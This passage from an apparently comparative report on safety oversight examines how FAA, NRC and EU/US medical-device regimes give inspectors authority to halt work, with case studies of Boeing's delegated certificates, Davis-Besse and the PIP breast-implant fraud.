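The FAA itself can also override a unit member's refusal. FAA employees described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the unit members and the FAA's oversight team, without consulting either. A unit member could therefore risk her career by refusing and then find that the FAA had sided with her employer.

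### Taking back the last signature

By the time the panel met, the FAA had taken back the power to approve Boeing's aircraft for delivery. On 26 November 2019 it reserved to its own employees the right to issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX. It did the same for the 787 in stages. First it kept the certificates for four aircraft and warned that it could extend this to others, according to the Daily Times' *New Boeing 787 inspections signal tougher FAA oversight*. On 15 February 2022 it extended this to every 787. Michigan Public (2022) reported that Boeing had delivered no new 787 passenger jets since May 2021 because of flaws such as unacceptable gaps between fuselage panels.

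FAA managers told the Office of Inspector General that unit members are most likely to face undue pressure at the final inspection, because it is the last step before Boeing can deliver an aircraft. The experience of Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant that assembled the MAX, suggests what the atmosphere was like. In June 2018 he warned the head of the 737 programme, Scott Campbell, that exhausted employees were bypassing established processes to keep to the schedule, and recommended temporarily shutting down the production line. When they met in July, Pierson told him that the military would stop in such circumstances. By Pierson's account, Campbell replied that "the military is not a profit-making organization". Pierson had no power to halt the line. Boeing kept increasing production, and he retired in August. Nobody has shown that the factory's problems caused either crash.

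In August 2023 some FAA officials tried to give the final inspections back to Boeing. The official who drafted the request said that the quality of Boeing's aircraft had steadily improved. The auditors fitted a trend line to that official's own 737 data and found that the average number of issues per inspection was rising by 0.091 a month, or nearly three more issues per aircraft between December 2020 and July 2023. The rise doesn't prove that the 737 was getting worse, since the inspectors may have become better at finding faults, but it doesn't support the claim that quality was improving. For the 787, the FAA had done only three inspections.

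The auditors also asked which criteria Boeing had to meet to regain the authority. The FAA said criteria existed but could not produce them. The managers who wanted to return the inspections to Boeing didn't know about the open investigations into undue pressure, which another part of the same FAA branch was handling.

Senior officials had not yet approved the request when, on 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused doorway blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the panel to repair some rivets, and a photograph shows it closed again with bolts missing in three visible places. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. Only FAA employees could issue certificates for the MAX at that time, so Boeing neither employed nor paid the inspector who approved it. Independence alone is therefore unlikely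 to fix final inspections, because the inspector sees a finished cabin and has little chance of noticing missing bolts behind the wall.

After the accident, the FAA refused to let Boeing expand 737 production until quality improved. Boeing could not override this halt, which cost it money.

### What alternate weeks can show

Boeing got the final inspections back in two stages. From 29 September 2025, its unit members and FAA inspectors issued certificates in alternate weeks for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. On 17 July 2026, the FAA announced that Boeing could issue all the certificates for both models from 20 July. FAA (2026) based the decision on eight months of "comparable production quality findings" from the two sets of inspectors. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly*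 (2026) called Boeing's progress in regaining its regulators' trust crucial to its plans to raise production.

Alternating the weeks was a sensible design and much better than the 2023 attempt. Both groups inspected aircraft from the same production lines over the same period, so if unit members had been approving aircraft without inspecting them properly, they should have recorded noticeably fewer faults than the FAA did. The comparison would be less reliable if Boeing could choose which aircraft to present in which week, and inspectors had told the auditors that Boeing could change its task schedules without notice.

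The FAA's announcement doesn't give the number of aircraft, the number of faults, the definition of a finding or how large a difference would still have counted as comparable. These omissions matter because serious defects are rare. Suppose one aircraft in 200 has a dangerous fault that FAA inspectors would always catch and unit members would always miss. If each group inspects 200 aircraft, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the FAA's aircraft has the fault. Both groups would then report zero dangerous faults, and the comparison would not show that unit members miss every one. It also would not reveal a fault that neither group could see, such as the missing bolts on the Alaska Airlines aircraft.

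The trial also took place under unusual conditions. Boeing knew that the FAA would compare the results and that a good outcome would restore its full authority, so it had a strong reason to leave its unit members alone for eight months, and it has less reason to do so now. Most faults that an inspector finds are presumably cheap to fix, so agreement on the average number is weak evidence that a unit member would refuse a certificate at the end of a bad quarter, with an airline waiting and her supervisor setting her pay.

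The case for returning the certificates is stronger if the final inspection was never the best place to catch such defects. FAA inspectors can now spend more time on the factory floor, where someone might have seen the missing bolts. But the FAA could have kept issuing the certificates itself in occasional weeks, chosen at random and unannounced, which would have cost little and allowed the comparison to continue. The FAA has promised further inspections, audits and monitoring, and says it will watch Boeing's safety culture closely.

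The Office of Inspector General had recommended that the FAA set specific, measurable criteria before returning any authority, and the FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025. One day before the deadline, the FAA began sharing the work of issuing certificates with Boeing. It did not state the criteria in either of its announcements. Boeing's wider authorisation, which covers all the work its unit members do for the FAA, comes up for renewal in 2028.

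## Nuclear power: quality staff, reactor operators and a regulator paid by fees

A nuclear reactor runs for decades, so someone has to be able to stop it while it is running. At an American nuclear plant, quality assurance staff can hold up a part or a job, and the operators in the control room can shut down the reactor. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects the plants, can order the owner to shut down. The owner employs the quality staff and the operators, and the industry pays most of the NRC's budget.

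### Quality staff

Quality assurance means checking that the equipment safety depends on is properly designed, made, installed and maintained. The federal rules for it are in Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the main body of regulations for power reactors. Criterion I, the first of 18, covers organisation and requires quality staff to have enough authority and freedom to identify problems, propose solutions and verify that the solutions are carried out. They must also report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations" (quoted in a presentation by NRC, 2009). CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations, showed the same requirement in August 2026.

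An inspector who checks welds therefore shouldn't report to the supervisor who has to finish the welding on time. Criterion I doesn't specify whom she should report to. Each company can choose its own structure, provided that quality staff have direct access to managers who can act. This gives quality staff some managerial independence, but they and the builders ultimately report to the same executive, who wants the plant to run. Appendix B also doesn't require quality staff to have a separate budget.

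Quality staff can halt individual jobs. Appendix B provides for hold points, stages beyond which work may not continue until a designated person consents. Under NQA-1, an industry standard quoted by EFCOG, a group of Energy Department contractors, quality staff are also expected to make sure that nobody installs or uses a defective item until someone has properly dealt with the defect. NQA-1's requirement for independence from cost and schedule omits the qualifier "when opposed to safety considerations". The omission is an improvement, because a manager in a hurry can easily decide that a problem has nothing to do with safety.

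At Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut, the rules failed to protect workers who were supposed to report safety problems. All three reactors shut down in early 1996 because such problems had accumulated. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) says that investigations by the owner, a contractor and the NRC all found that the problems had built up because workers feared retaliation for reporting them. One reactor never restarted, and the other two stayed shut for more than two years and more than three years. The NRC fined the owner $2.1 million, a record at the time, but the repairs and lost revenue cost far more and nearly bankrupted the company.

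According to a report reproduced in EFMR's *Cumulative Effects of Regulation?*, Millstone's owner stopped the reactors itself and could not restart them without the NRC's approval. The NRC therefore didn't need to order that shutdown. Once a reactor has stopped, the regulator only has to withhold approval, which is easier than ordering a shutdown, and the owner has to make the case for running it again.

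The retaliation that Millstone's workers feared is illegal. Section 50.7 of the regulations forbids an employer to punish someone for reporting a safety violation to the company or the NRC. It also protects an employee who refuses to do something unlawful, if she has told her employer why it is unlawful. An employee whose company retaliates can ask the Department of Labor for reinstatement and back pay, and the NRC can penalise the company. But retaliation is hard to prove, as it is for Boeing's unit members.

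### Who can shut down the reactor

NRC rules allow only licensed operators to work a reactor's controls. The NRC licenses the operators, but the company chooses, pays and promotes them. This division dates from the 1950s, when Harold Price, the director of the government's regulatory staff, proposed copying the system for pilots. Officials would examine a person's competence and health, and management would judge whether he was reliable, according to the NRC's history of operator licensing.

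An operator who believes the reactor is in danger can shut it down without asking management. The standard on which plants have based their procedures makes this a duty as well as a right. *Authority To Operate Equipment*, guidance on running control rooms, describes the same principle for emergencies generally, in which operators immediately do what safety requires without prior approval and promptly inform their supervisors. Supervisors in the control room are expected not to operate the equipment themselves.

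Many reactor shutdowns are automatic, so they don't depend on anyone having the courage to order them. Instruments continuously monitor conditions such as pressure and temperature. If a reading passes a set limit, the protection system inserts control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. Engineers chose those limits in advance, when they weren't under pressure from mounting financial losses.

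A reactor can still be dangerous after the chain reaction stops, because the fuel continues to give off heat. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the reactor shut down automatically within seconds. The operators had all the authority they needed to protect the plant, but they then misread the state of the reactor and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

The regulations also allow for emergencies in which following the rules would be dangerous. Section 50.54(x) lets a plant depart from its licence if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action is apparent that would protect people equally well. Section 50.54(y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the departure first. A senior operator is always on shift, so the plant doesn't have to find an executive or telephone the NRC for approval.

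For slower problems, the licence sets limits on how the plant may operate. An owner who cannot meet a limit must shut down the reactor or follow a permitted remedy, according to the version of this rule for new reactor designs republished by CustomsMobile. NIRS, an anti-nuclear campaign group, says operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had to begin shutting down within six hours of determining that the reactor was leaking, and reach a cold shutdown within 30. These deadlines ran only from that determination, and it was difficult to get anyone to make it.

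### The order that the NRC drafted for Davis-Besse

The NRC can order a nuclear plant to shut down. In 1987 it ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty, and in 2001 it nearly ordered the same at Davis-Besse.

Davis-Besse's fuel sits in a steel vessel under an 80-ton lid, the reactor vessel head. Sixty-nine tubes called nozzles pass through the head and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps to control the reaction but can corrode carbon steel if it leaks. In 2001 cracked nozzles turned up at another plant. A broken nozzle could shoot out of the head and let cooling water escape, so in August the NRC asked owners of vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or show that they could safely wait. Inspection required a shutdown, and Davis-Besse's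 owner, the FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002.

GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a study by Congress's auditors, describes what the NRC's staff knew. All six other reactors by the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles and leaks. FirstEnergy had not recently examined all of Davis-Besse's nozzles, and one of its managers agreed that the reactor probably had a leak too. A leak would have violated the licence, but the NRC believed it needed direct proof to order a shutdown on those grounds. It could not get that proof without shutting the reactor down, a difficulty NASA's engineers would soon face over Columbia.

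The staff instead drafted an order on the grounds that the plant might be in a hazardous condition. They had no guidance for deciding whether to shut a plant down, so they borrowed the guidance for changing a plant's licence, which lists five safety principles. In September they concluded that Davis-Besse met only one of them, and later that it probably didn't meet that one either. On 21 November the head of reactor regulation sent the draft order to the commissioners.

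At the end of the month, the NRC asked whether FirstEnergy could do anything to persuade the agency not to issue the order. The next day, the company offered to lower the reactor's temperature from 605 to 598 degrees Fahrenheit, assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed, and shut down by 16 February. One NRC official called the measures "window dressing". The staff thought the dedicated operator would reduce the risk significantly. After accepting the offer, the NRC learned that this operator would also have other duties, but it still never issued the order.

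On 7 March 2002, with the reactor shut down, FirstEnergy discovered a cavity the size of a pineapple in the vessel head. According to Nuclear Engineering International, leaking boric acid had eaten through the carbon steel, normally 165 millimetres thick, and left only a stainless steel lining of 6.35 millimetres. The lining was not designed to hold the pressure, and it had bulged slightly and showed signs of cracking. If it had given way and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC required its approval for any restart (NRC, 2002) and did not give it for two years.

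### How much the owner's costs counted

The NRC's internal inspector general reported in December 2002 that the delay was driven "in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy, and that the NRC seemed to have adopted an unreasonably high burden of proof for shutting down a plant.

The NRC's chairman, replying on behalf of all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, called most of the findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading" (Meserve, 2003). He argued that the relevant staff had unanimously found no significant safety concern that would prevent the plant from running until February. He wrote that the cracks were within the range the staff had predicted, that the staff had not known about the corrosion, and that they would have issued the order if FirstEnergy had not justified its delay.

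George Mulley, a senior investigator in the inspector general's office, stood by the report but told ENR that it did not accuse the staff of giving costs too much weight or of sacrificing safety. GAO could not settle the matter because the NRC had kept no record of the meeting at which it made the decision, but it found that the staff were less united than Meserve suggested. Some were worried about letting the reactor run, although none told managers that a nozzle was likely to break loose. One official had favoured ordering a shutdown by the end of December.

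The staff justified waiting partly by estimating a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked nozzle would cause a serious loss of cooling water, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a loss would damage the core. Multiplying these gives about a 1 in 18,500 chance of core damage per year, which roughly doubled the plant's existing risk. For the seven weeks of delay, the NRC put the added risk at 1 in 200,000, though its own annual figure gives about 1 in 144,000. Even 1 in 200,000 was ten times the acceptable level suggested in its guidance for relaxing a plant's operating limits. Officials told GAO they had accepted the risk because the delay was temporary and the agency had at times allowed much higher risks at other plants.

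It would have been reasonable to consider the cost of stopping if the risk estimate had been sound, but it left out corrosion, which turned out to be the real danger. FirstEnergy later agreed to pay more than $23 million in fines, which prosecutors said reflected its revenue from the delay. If the seven weeks were worth that much, then at the estimated risk of 1 in 200,000, an accident would have had to cause $4.6 trillion of harm to justify shutting down early. GAO's consultants thought that a proper calculation of the estimate's uncertainty would probably have shown it to be of questionable value.

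GAO recommended that the NRC write guidance specifically for shutdown decisions. The NRC disagreed and complained that a draft of GAO's report lacked a balanced perspective (NRC, 2004). GAO had the stronger argument, because FirstEnergy would have had less room to negotiate if the staff had agreed beforehand how much evidence would justify a shutdown.

### False reports and the penalties for them

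FirstEnergy had also misled the NRC. It sent the agency five letters arguing that its past inspections were good enough, and later admitted that the government could prove its employees had knowingly made false statements. The indictment, described in the Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006), alleged that employees claimed to have inspected parts of the head that nobody could inspect.

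The trouble went back at least to May 2000, when FirstEnergy restarted the reactor with boric acid still on the head. According to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Proposed Imposition of Civil Penalties* (2005), the company had closed at least three internal reports about the deposits without finding their source. The restart schedule had determined how much cleaning the staff could do, which the quality rules were supposed to prevent. The NRC wrote that it would have shut the plant down immediately if it had known about the leak. But false reports were only part of the reason it didn't know. Its own resident inspector had seen evidence of rust and boric acid on the head in 2000 and had not recognised what it meant.

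The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, which NRC (2006) called the largest fine in its history. The legal maximum for the main violation alone was about $75 million, but the agency took into account how much the long shutdown had already cost the company. In January 2006 FirstEnergy agreed to pay another $28 million, including $4.3 million for community projects, to avoid prosecution. It could not legally pass either fine on to customers, according to the Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006).

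A fine equal to the profit from a violation deters a company only if it expects to be caught every time. If it expects to be caught half the time, the fine has to be at least twice the profit. FirstEnergy's heaviest penalty was the two-year shutdown, which it would have avoided if the cavity had never formed.

Prosecutors also charged two former employees, David Geisen and Andrew Siemaszko, and a contractor, Rodney Cook. Juries convicted Geisen and Siemaszko and acquitted Cook. NRC (2005) had already barred Siemaszko, an engineer, from working at the plants it regulates. Nobody charged the senior executives responsible for the schedule.

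### Who pays the NRC

Companies such as FirstEnergy pay for most of the NRC's work. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act requires the agency to recover about 100 per cent of its budget, apart from certain excluded activities, through fees. Its 2026 financial year budget is $971.5 million, according to the NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). After exclusions of $152.6 million and small billing adjustments, fees must cover $818.8 million, or 84 per cent of the total.

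About $188 million of this comes from service fees for particular inspections and applications, which the NRC charges at a standard rate of $337 an hour. The other $631 million comes from annual fees. The annual fee for an operating power reactor is $5,554,000, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

This differs from the arrangement at NASA before the Columbia disaster, when the shuttle programme paid for its own safety reviews and could decide which ones to buy. A reactor's owner must pay the NRC whether or not it likes the findings, and cannot switch to a more agreeable regulator. Congress decides how much the agency can spend, so the NRC doesn't lose money by shutting down a reactor for a month. A common fund for AI evaluators would also rely on compulsory fees rather than payments from clients.

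Compulsory fees don't remove all of the industry's influence, because companies that pay for a regulator have a reason to lobby Congress for a smaller one. The fees also don't ensure that a regulator will act firmly. The NRC was lenient with Davis-Besse, though nobody has suggested it did this to protect its own income. The inspector general noted that considering the owner's costs fitted one of the NRC's official goals, reducing unnecessary regulatory burden.

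Caps on many of the NRC's service fees took effect in August 2026. They apply to requests for which the NRC must write a final safety evaluation, and are meant to enforce deadlines. NRC (2026) said they would give companies greater certainty about costs. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which generally supports fee reform, had asked the agency to drop them because it had legal concerns and doubted that they would make the NRC more efficient or accountable. The caps also put a new pressure on reviewers, because once a review reaches its cap, the applicant pays nothing for further questions and the NRC has to find the money elsewhere.

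### Separating regulators from promoters

A regulator also comes under pressure from a government that wants reactors built. In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission at first both promoted nuclear power and judged whether it was safe. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission, giving regulation to the NRC and research and development to a separate agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

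The 1974 Act also protected the NRC's five commissioners. They serve fixed terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. Under the Act, the president can remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

Japan made a similar separation almost four decades later. When the Fukushima Daiichi plant melted down in March 2011, Japan's nuclear safety agency belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. An investigation commissioned by parliament concluded in 2012 that the industry had captured its regulators. That September the government replaced the agency with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the ministry. The new law also restricted the authority's staff from returning to departments that promote nuclear energy, which gives them less reason to avoid conflict with those departments.

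In November 2024 the new body refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because it could not rule out an active fault beneath the building. This was its first formal refusal under the standards adopted after Fukushima. The decision tested the reform, because the owner wanted to run the reactor and the government wanted more nuclear power.

### The dispute over the NRC since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and to decide on reactor licences within 18 months. The order argues that the NRC guards against remote risks without properly weighing the drawbacks of having fewer reactors, and that its hourly fees reward slow reviews. Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the reactor operator Constellation, attended the signing and complained of "answering silly questions, not the important ones", according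 to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*.

The complaint that the NRC is too cautious is plausible. The agency gets much of the blame for an accident but bears almost none of the cost of a delay, so it has reason to keep asking questions. Davis-Besse doesn't disprove this, because that reactor was already running. An agency that puts off hard decisions can be too slow both to approve new reactors and to shut down running ones.

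The claim about hourly fees is weaker because the NRC's total fee income depends on the budget that Congress sets, and annual fees cover whatever service fees do not. Extra hours on one application therefore mostly shift costs from existing plants to the applicant. A heavy workload might help the NRC argue for a bigger budget, but that reward is much less direct.

Critics of the order mainly worry about who will control the NRC. When Trump signed it, the White House said it would not remove any commissioners. Three weeks later he dismissed one of them, Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman. Hanson said Trump had dismissed him without cause and contrary to existing law. The White House replied that organisations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals, and that the president may remove people who exercise his executive authority. An order from February 2025 had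 already required independent agencies to submit their significant regulations to the White House for review.

A serious argument for the president's position is that voters can remove a president who regulates badly but cannot remove a commissioner. However, this president has made building reactors quickly a national policy. If he can dismiss commissioners at will, the people who may have to refuse a licence depend for their jobs on someone who wants it granted, which Congress was trying to avoid in 1974. It would be hard to tell whether this had affected a vote, because the record would look the same whether a commissioner agreed or gave in.

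Trump's orders also let the Departments of Energy and Defense authorise reactors on federal land for national security purposes, with no direct role for the NRC. The Department of Energy also promotes nuclear power, so the same agency once again promotes reactors and judges their safety.

### The new rules in late 2026

The NRC has finished several parts of the overhaul. In March 2026 it approved Part 53, an optional route to a licence for new kinds of reactor that relies more heavily on calculated risks. The final version drops a proposed requirement to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*), though the NRC's general radiation standards still apply. Greater reliance on calculated risks makes it more important to estimate their uncertainty, which the NRC failed to do at Davis-Besse.

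In the autumn the NRC finalised a rule that lets companies support a commercial application with data from reactors they have demonstrated for the Energy or Defense departments. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls it the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order. Opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists and Oregon's energy department, feared that the rule could bypass independent civilian oversight, partly because some of the data may be classified. The NRC answered that it would still review each application independently and that the rule delegated none of its functions, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Guidance on using such earlier approvals took effect on 23 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for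 DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for hearings in which opponents contest a licence, and applies to cases announced from 3 December. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the NRC dropped its proposals to limit representation by non-lawyers and to make opponents argue the merits of their objections before it agreed to hear them.

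Two weeks later the NRC moved to narrow the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts established by law in 1957. The committee would no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research. It would also lose the right to recommend a new regulation and receive a reply within 90 days. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the change takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December. The committee only advises, but it can raise problems that NRC staff have missed, such as the most important one at Davis-Besse.

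In June the NRC left the order's fixed deadlines for licensing decisions to a later rule. The agency can still refuse an application under a deadline, but its staff then have to explain what is wrong with the design, which takes expertise that the NRC is losing. It expected to have the equivalent of about 121 fewer full-time staff working directly on its programmes in the 2026 financial year, mainly because of resignations, and the White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs in 2027. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those who had left were "the very senior, most experienced folks", and that interns and fellows would replace them.

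## Medical devices: compliance officers, certifiers and trial committees

A reactor's owner must pay the NRC and cannot choose another regulator. In the European Union, a company that makes heart valves or breast implants chooses and pays the private firm that decides whether it may sell them. In the United States, a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), makes that decision and also charges fees. Both systems require the manufacturer to have its own staff check products before they leave the factory. A company that tests a device on patients often also pays an outside committee to advise it on when to stop the trial.

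### Quality staff under the new American rules

Since 2 February 2026, American law has required device makers to follow ISO 13485, an international standard for how a company designs, makes and checks its products. American statutes and regulations override the standard where the two conflict, according to the FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation (QMSR)* (2026).

Clause 5.5.1 of ISO 13485 requires top management to ensure that everyone who manages, performs or verifies work affecting quality has "the independence and authority necessary to perform these tasks" (quoted in Abboud, 2023, *ISO13485 clause 5.5.1 Requirements*). Each company must decide how much independence is necessary. A company must also put a manager in charge of its quality system. *Understanding QMS Requirements Under ISO 13485:2016*, a guide from the New Zealand government agency Callaghan Innovation, says that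 this manager must be free of conflicts of interest but may hold other jobs in the company. A small firm may find it hard to avoid a conflict if the manager also runs production.

Under the standard, a company cannot release a product until it has completed the checks it planned, and it must record who authorised the release. It can still ship a product that fails a requirement if an authorised person approves a "concession" and the product remains legal. Quality staff can therefore halt a batch if the company's procedures require their signature, but the standard requires neither their signature nor a separate budget for them.

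The old American rule required every design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review. The new rule has no such explicit requirement, as the FDA acknowledged in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024). The agency argued that companies needed flexibility to balance independent review against their other uses of staff. The old requirement was modest, since a close colleague could satisfy it, but it at least barred the people directly responsible for a stage from being its only reviewers.

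In exchange, the FDA's inspectors gained access to internal audit reports, which companies could previously withhold. Several commenters wanted to keep this exemption so that the reports would stay complete and useful. The FDA refused, partly because foreign regulators could already read such reports. The commenters had a point, because an auditor may write less frankly for a regulator than for a manager, but an inspector who reads the report can act on its findings.

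ISO 13485 does not protect quality staff from reprisal. In 2011 Congress protected food workers who report safety violations, but it passed no equivalent law for employees of device makers. They have to rely on more general laws, such as the False Claims Act, which protects employees who try to stop fraud against the government.

### Europe's compliance officers

The EU's Medical Device Regulation goes further by requiring every manufacturer, under Article 15, to have at least one "person responsible for regulatory compliance". The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Article 15 of the medical device regulation (MDR)* (2023), written by representatives of the member states, explains the role but is not legally binding. This person needs either four years' experience or a relevant degree and one year's experience, and must be an employee. Companies with fewer than 50 staff and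 no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets may use a contractor instead.

The officer must ensure that the company checks devices before releasing them, keeps its technical documents up to date, monitors its products after sale and reports serious incidents. Article 15 doesn't expressly say that the officer can stop a release. The guidance suggests auditing or sampling the test records, and recommends that officers who cannot meet their obligations inform the manufacturer, which amounts to giving advice. *Qualified person*, published by the Johner Institute, a consultancy, argues that the responsibility must bring disciplinary powers with it. That is a sensible reading, but Article 15 doesn't state it. A company can remove the doubt by requiring the officer's signature on each release. Shipping without the signature would then breach the company's quality system, which the Regulation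 requires it to follow.

Article 15 also says that the officer "shall suffer no disadvantage" within the organisation for doing the job properly. This covers contractors too, and the guidance gives dismissal as an example of a disadvantage. The protection is clearer than what American quality staff have, but the company still sets the officer's pay and prospects. An officer passed over for promotion would find it about as hard to prove the reason as a Boeing engineer who approves designs for the FAA would.

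The officer's knowledge also depends on the company. The guidance tells manufacturers to supply all the information the officer needs, but they need only involve the officer in processes that the manufacturer "deems relevant". A manager can therefore avoid an awkward question by deciding that a meeting isn't relevant.

### What TÜV Rheinland missed

Before selling any but the lowest-risk devices in the EU, a manufacturer generally needs a certificate from a notified body. This is a certifier, usually a private company, that a national authority has approved. A notified body has the power to halt sales, because it can refuse a certificate or later suspend or withdraw it. But its income comes from the companies it certifies, and they can move to a competitor.

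The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received its implants before they left the market in 2010, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

PIP's certifier was the German company TÜV Rheinland. It visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and never ordered tests of the implants. It maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015). PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, told police that he ordered his staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. French health inspectors discovered the industrial silicone in March 2010, after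 doctors reported ruptured implants.

Mas could hide drums of silicone before an inspection, but it was much harder to hide that PIP had bought too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold. TÜV Rheinland said it had checked PIP's records of raw materials. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court* (2019) reports that the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil and criminal court, ruled in 2018 that the certifier should have investigated further and might then have noticed the discrepancy.

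The courts took more than a decade to decide how much TÜV Rheinland owed PIP's patients. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay €5.7 million to some 1,700 women. According to CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision*, the court thought a properly thorough inspection could have uncovered the fraud, and held that certifiers owed a duty to patients and distributors as well as to their clients. An appeal court cleared the company in 2015, so the women would have to repay the money.

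In February 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled in a separate German case that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The following year the Court of Cassation ordered a retrial in the French case and said that TÜV Rheinland had "an obligation of vigilance", while the company called the fraud "undetectable" (Medical Xpress' *German certifier in breast implant scandal set for retrial* (2018)).

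In 2021, several French appeal courts reached very different decisions within a few months, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). The Paris court rejected claims from women who had received their implants before September 2006. In two 2024 rulings, the Court of Cassation held that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts. Such inspections could have revealed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac in *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025).

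The criminal courts treated TÜV Rheinland as a victim of PIP's fraud, according to Citeline's *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*. It could still have been negligent, since inspectors are hired partly because manufacturers might lie. The prospect of paying damages probably had little influence on its inspectors. A surprise visit in 2005 would have risked annoying PIP and losing its business that year, whereas the first court order against TÜV Rheinland came eight years later.

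### The checks added after PIP

Several provisions of the EU's current device Regulation, adopted in 2017, address what went wrong at PIP. Notified bodies must audit a manufacturer at least once a year and make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, during which they must test a sample of devices. For the highest-risk class, which includes breast implants, they must test essential materials and, where appropriate, confirm that the quantities bought match the number of finished devices, a check PIP would have found very hard to pass.

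Other provisions are meant to stop the client's money from influencing the result. Assessors' pay may not depend on what they conclude, and a lead auditor should generally spend no more than three consecutive years on one manufacturer. A manufacturer cannot apply to two notified bodies at once for the same assessment, and it must disclose any earlier application that it withdrew or that another body refused. These rules make it harder to shop around for a lenient certifier. A notified body still loses income when a client leaves, although an assessor on a fixed salary feels that loss much less than the owners do.

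A shortage of certifiers may have protected their independence more than any of these rules, because a manufacturer that leaves a strict certifier while the others are busy may wait a long time for a replacement. The shortage also delays good devices. The EU extended its deadlines for moving to the new system several times because notified bodies lacked capacity, according to A&O Shearman's *Medical devices*.

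### Committees that see the results first

A manufacturer usually has to test a high-risk device on patients before selling it. In a well-designed trial, the sponsor, which is the company or institution running it, does not see which group of patients is doing better until the end. A data monitoring committee therefore reviews the results for each group at set intervals, in case the device is killing people, and recommends that the trial continue, change or stop. The committee is usually a few doctors and a statistician who have no other part in the trial.

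The trial committee knows more about the danger than the sponsor does, whereas the NRC had to rely on FirstEnergy for information about Davis-Besse. However, the committee can only make recommendations, and the sponsor makes the final decision. The FDA's rules for device trials do require a sponsor to stop the affected part of a trial within five working days of finding that an unexpected side effect poses an unreasonable risk. Hospital ethics committees and the FDA can also withdraw their permission, so a sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would have to defend its decision to them.

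The sponsor usually appoints the committee's members and pays them. The safeguards against the sponsor's influence are mostly guidance and custom. The FDA advises sponsors not to choose people with a substantial financial interest in the result, and sponsors normally pay members for their time, whatever the committee recommends. The FDA's mandatory financial disclosure rules cover the investigators who treat the patients but not the committee. For most trials, the sponsor also decides whether to have a committee. Members generally have careers elsewhere, so they depend on the sponsor far less than an employee would, though those who enjoy the work may want to be invited again.

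Committees also rely on statistical limits set before the trial begins. If a committee checks the results five times and stops as soon as there is less than a 5 per cent probability that luck alone would produce so large a difference, a device with no effect has about a 14 per cent chance of appearing to make a difference at one of the checks. One widely used scheme corrects for this by requiring a probability below about 1 in 200,000 at the first check and relaxing the limit to about 4 per cent by the last. Committees generally accept weaker evidence when the device appears to be causing harm, because stopping unnecessarily is then a less serious mistake than continuing.

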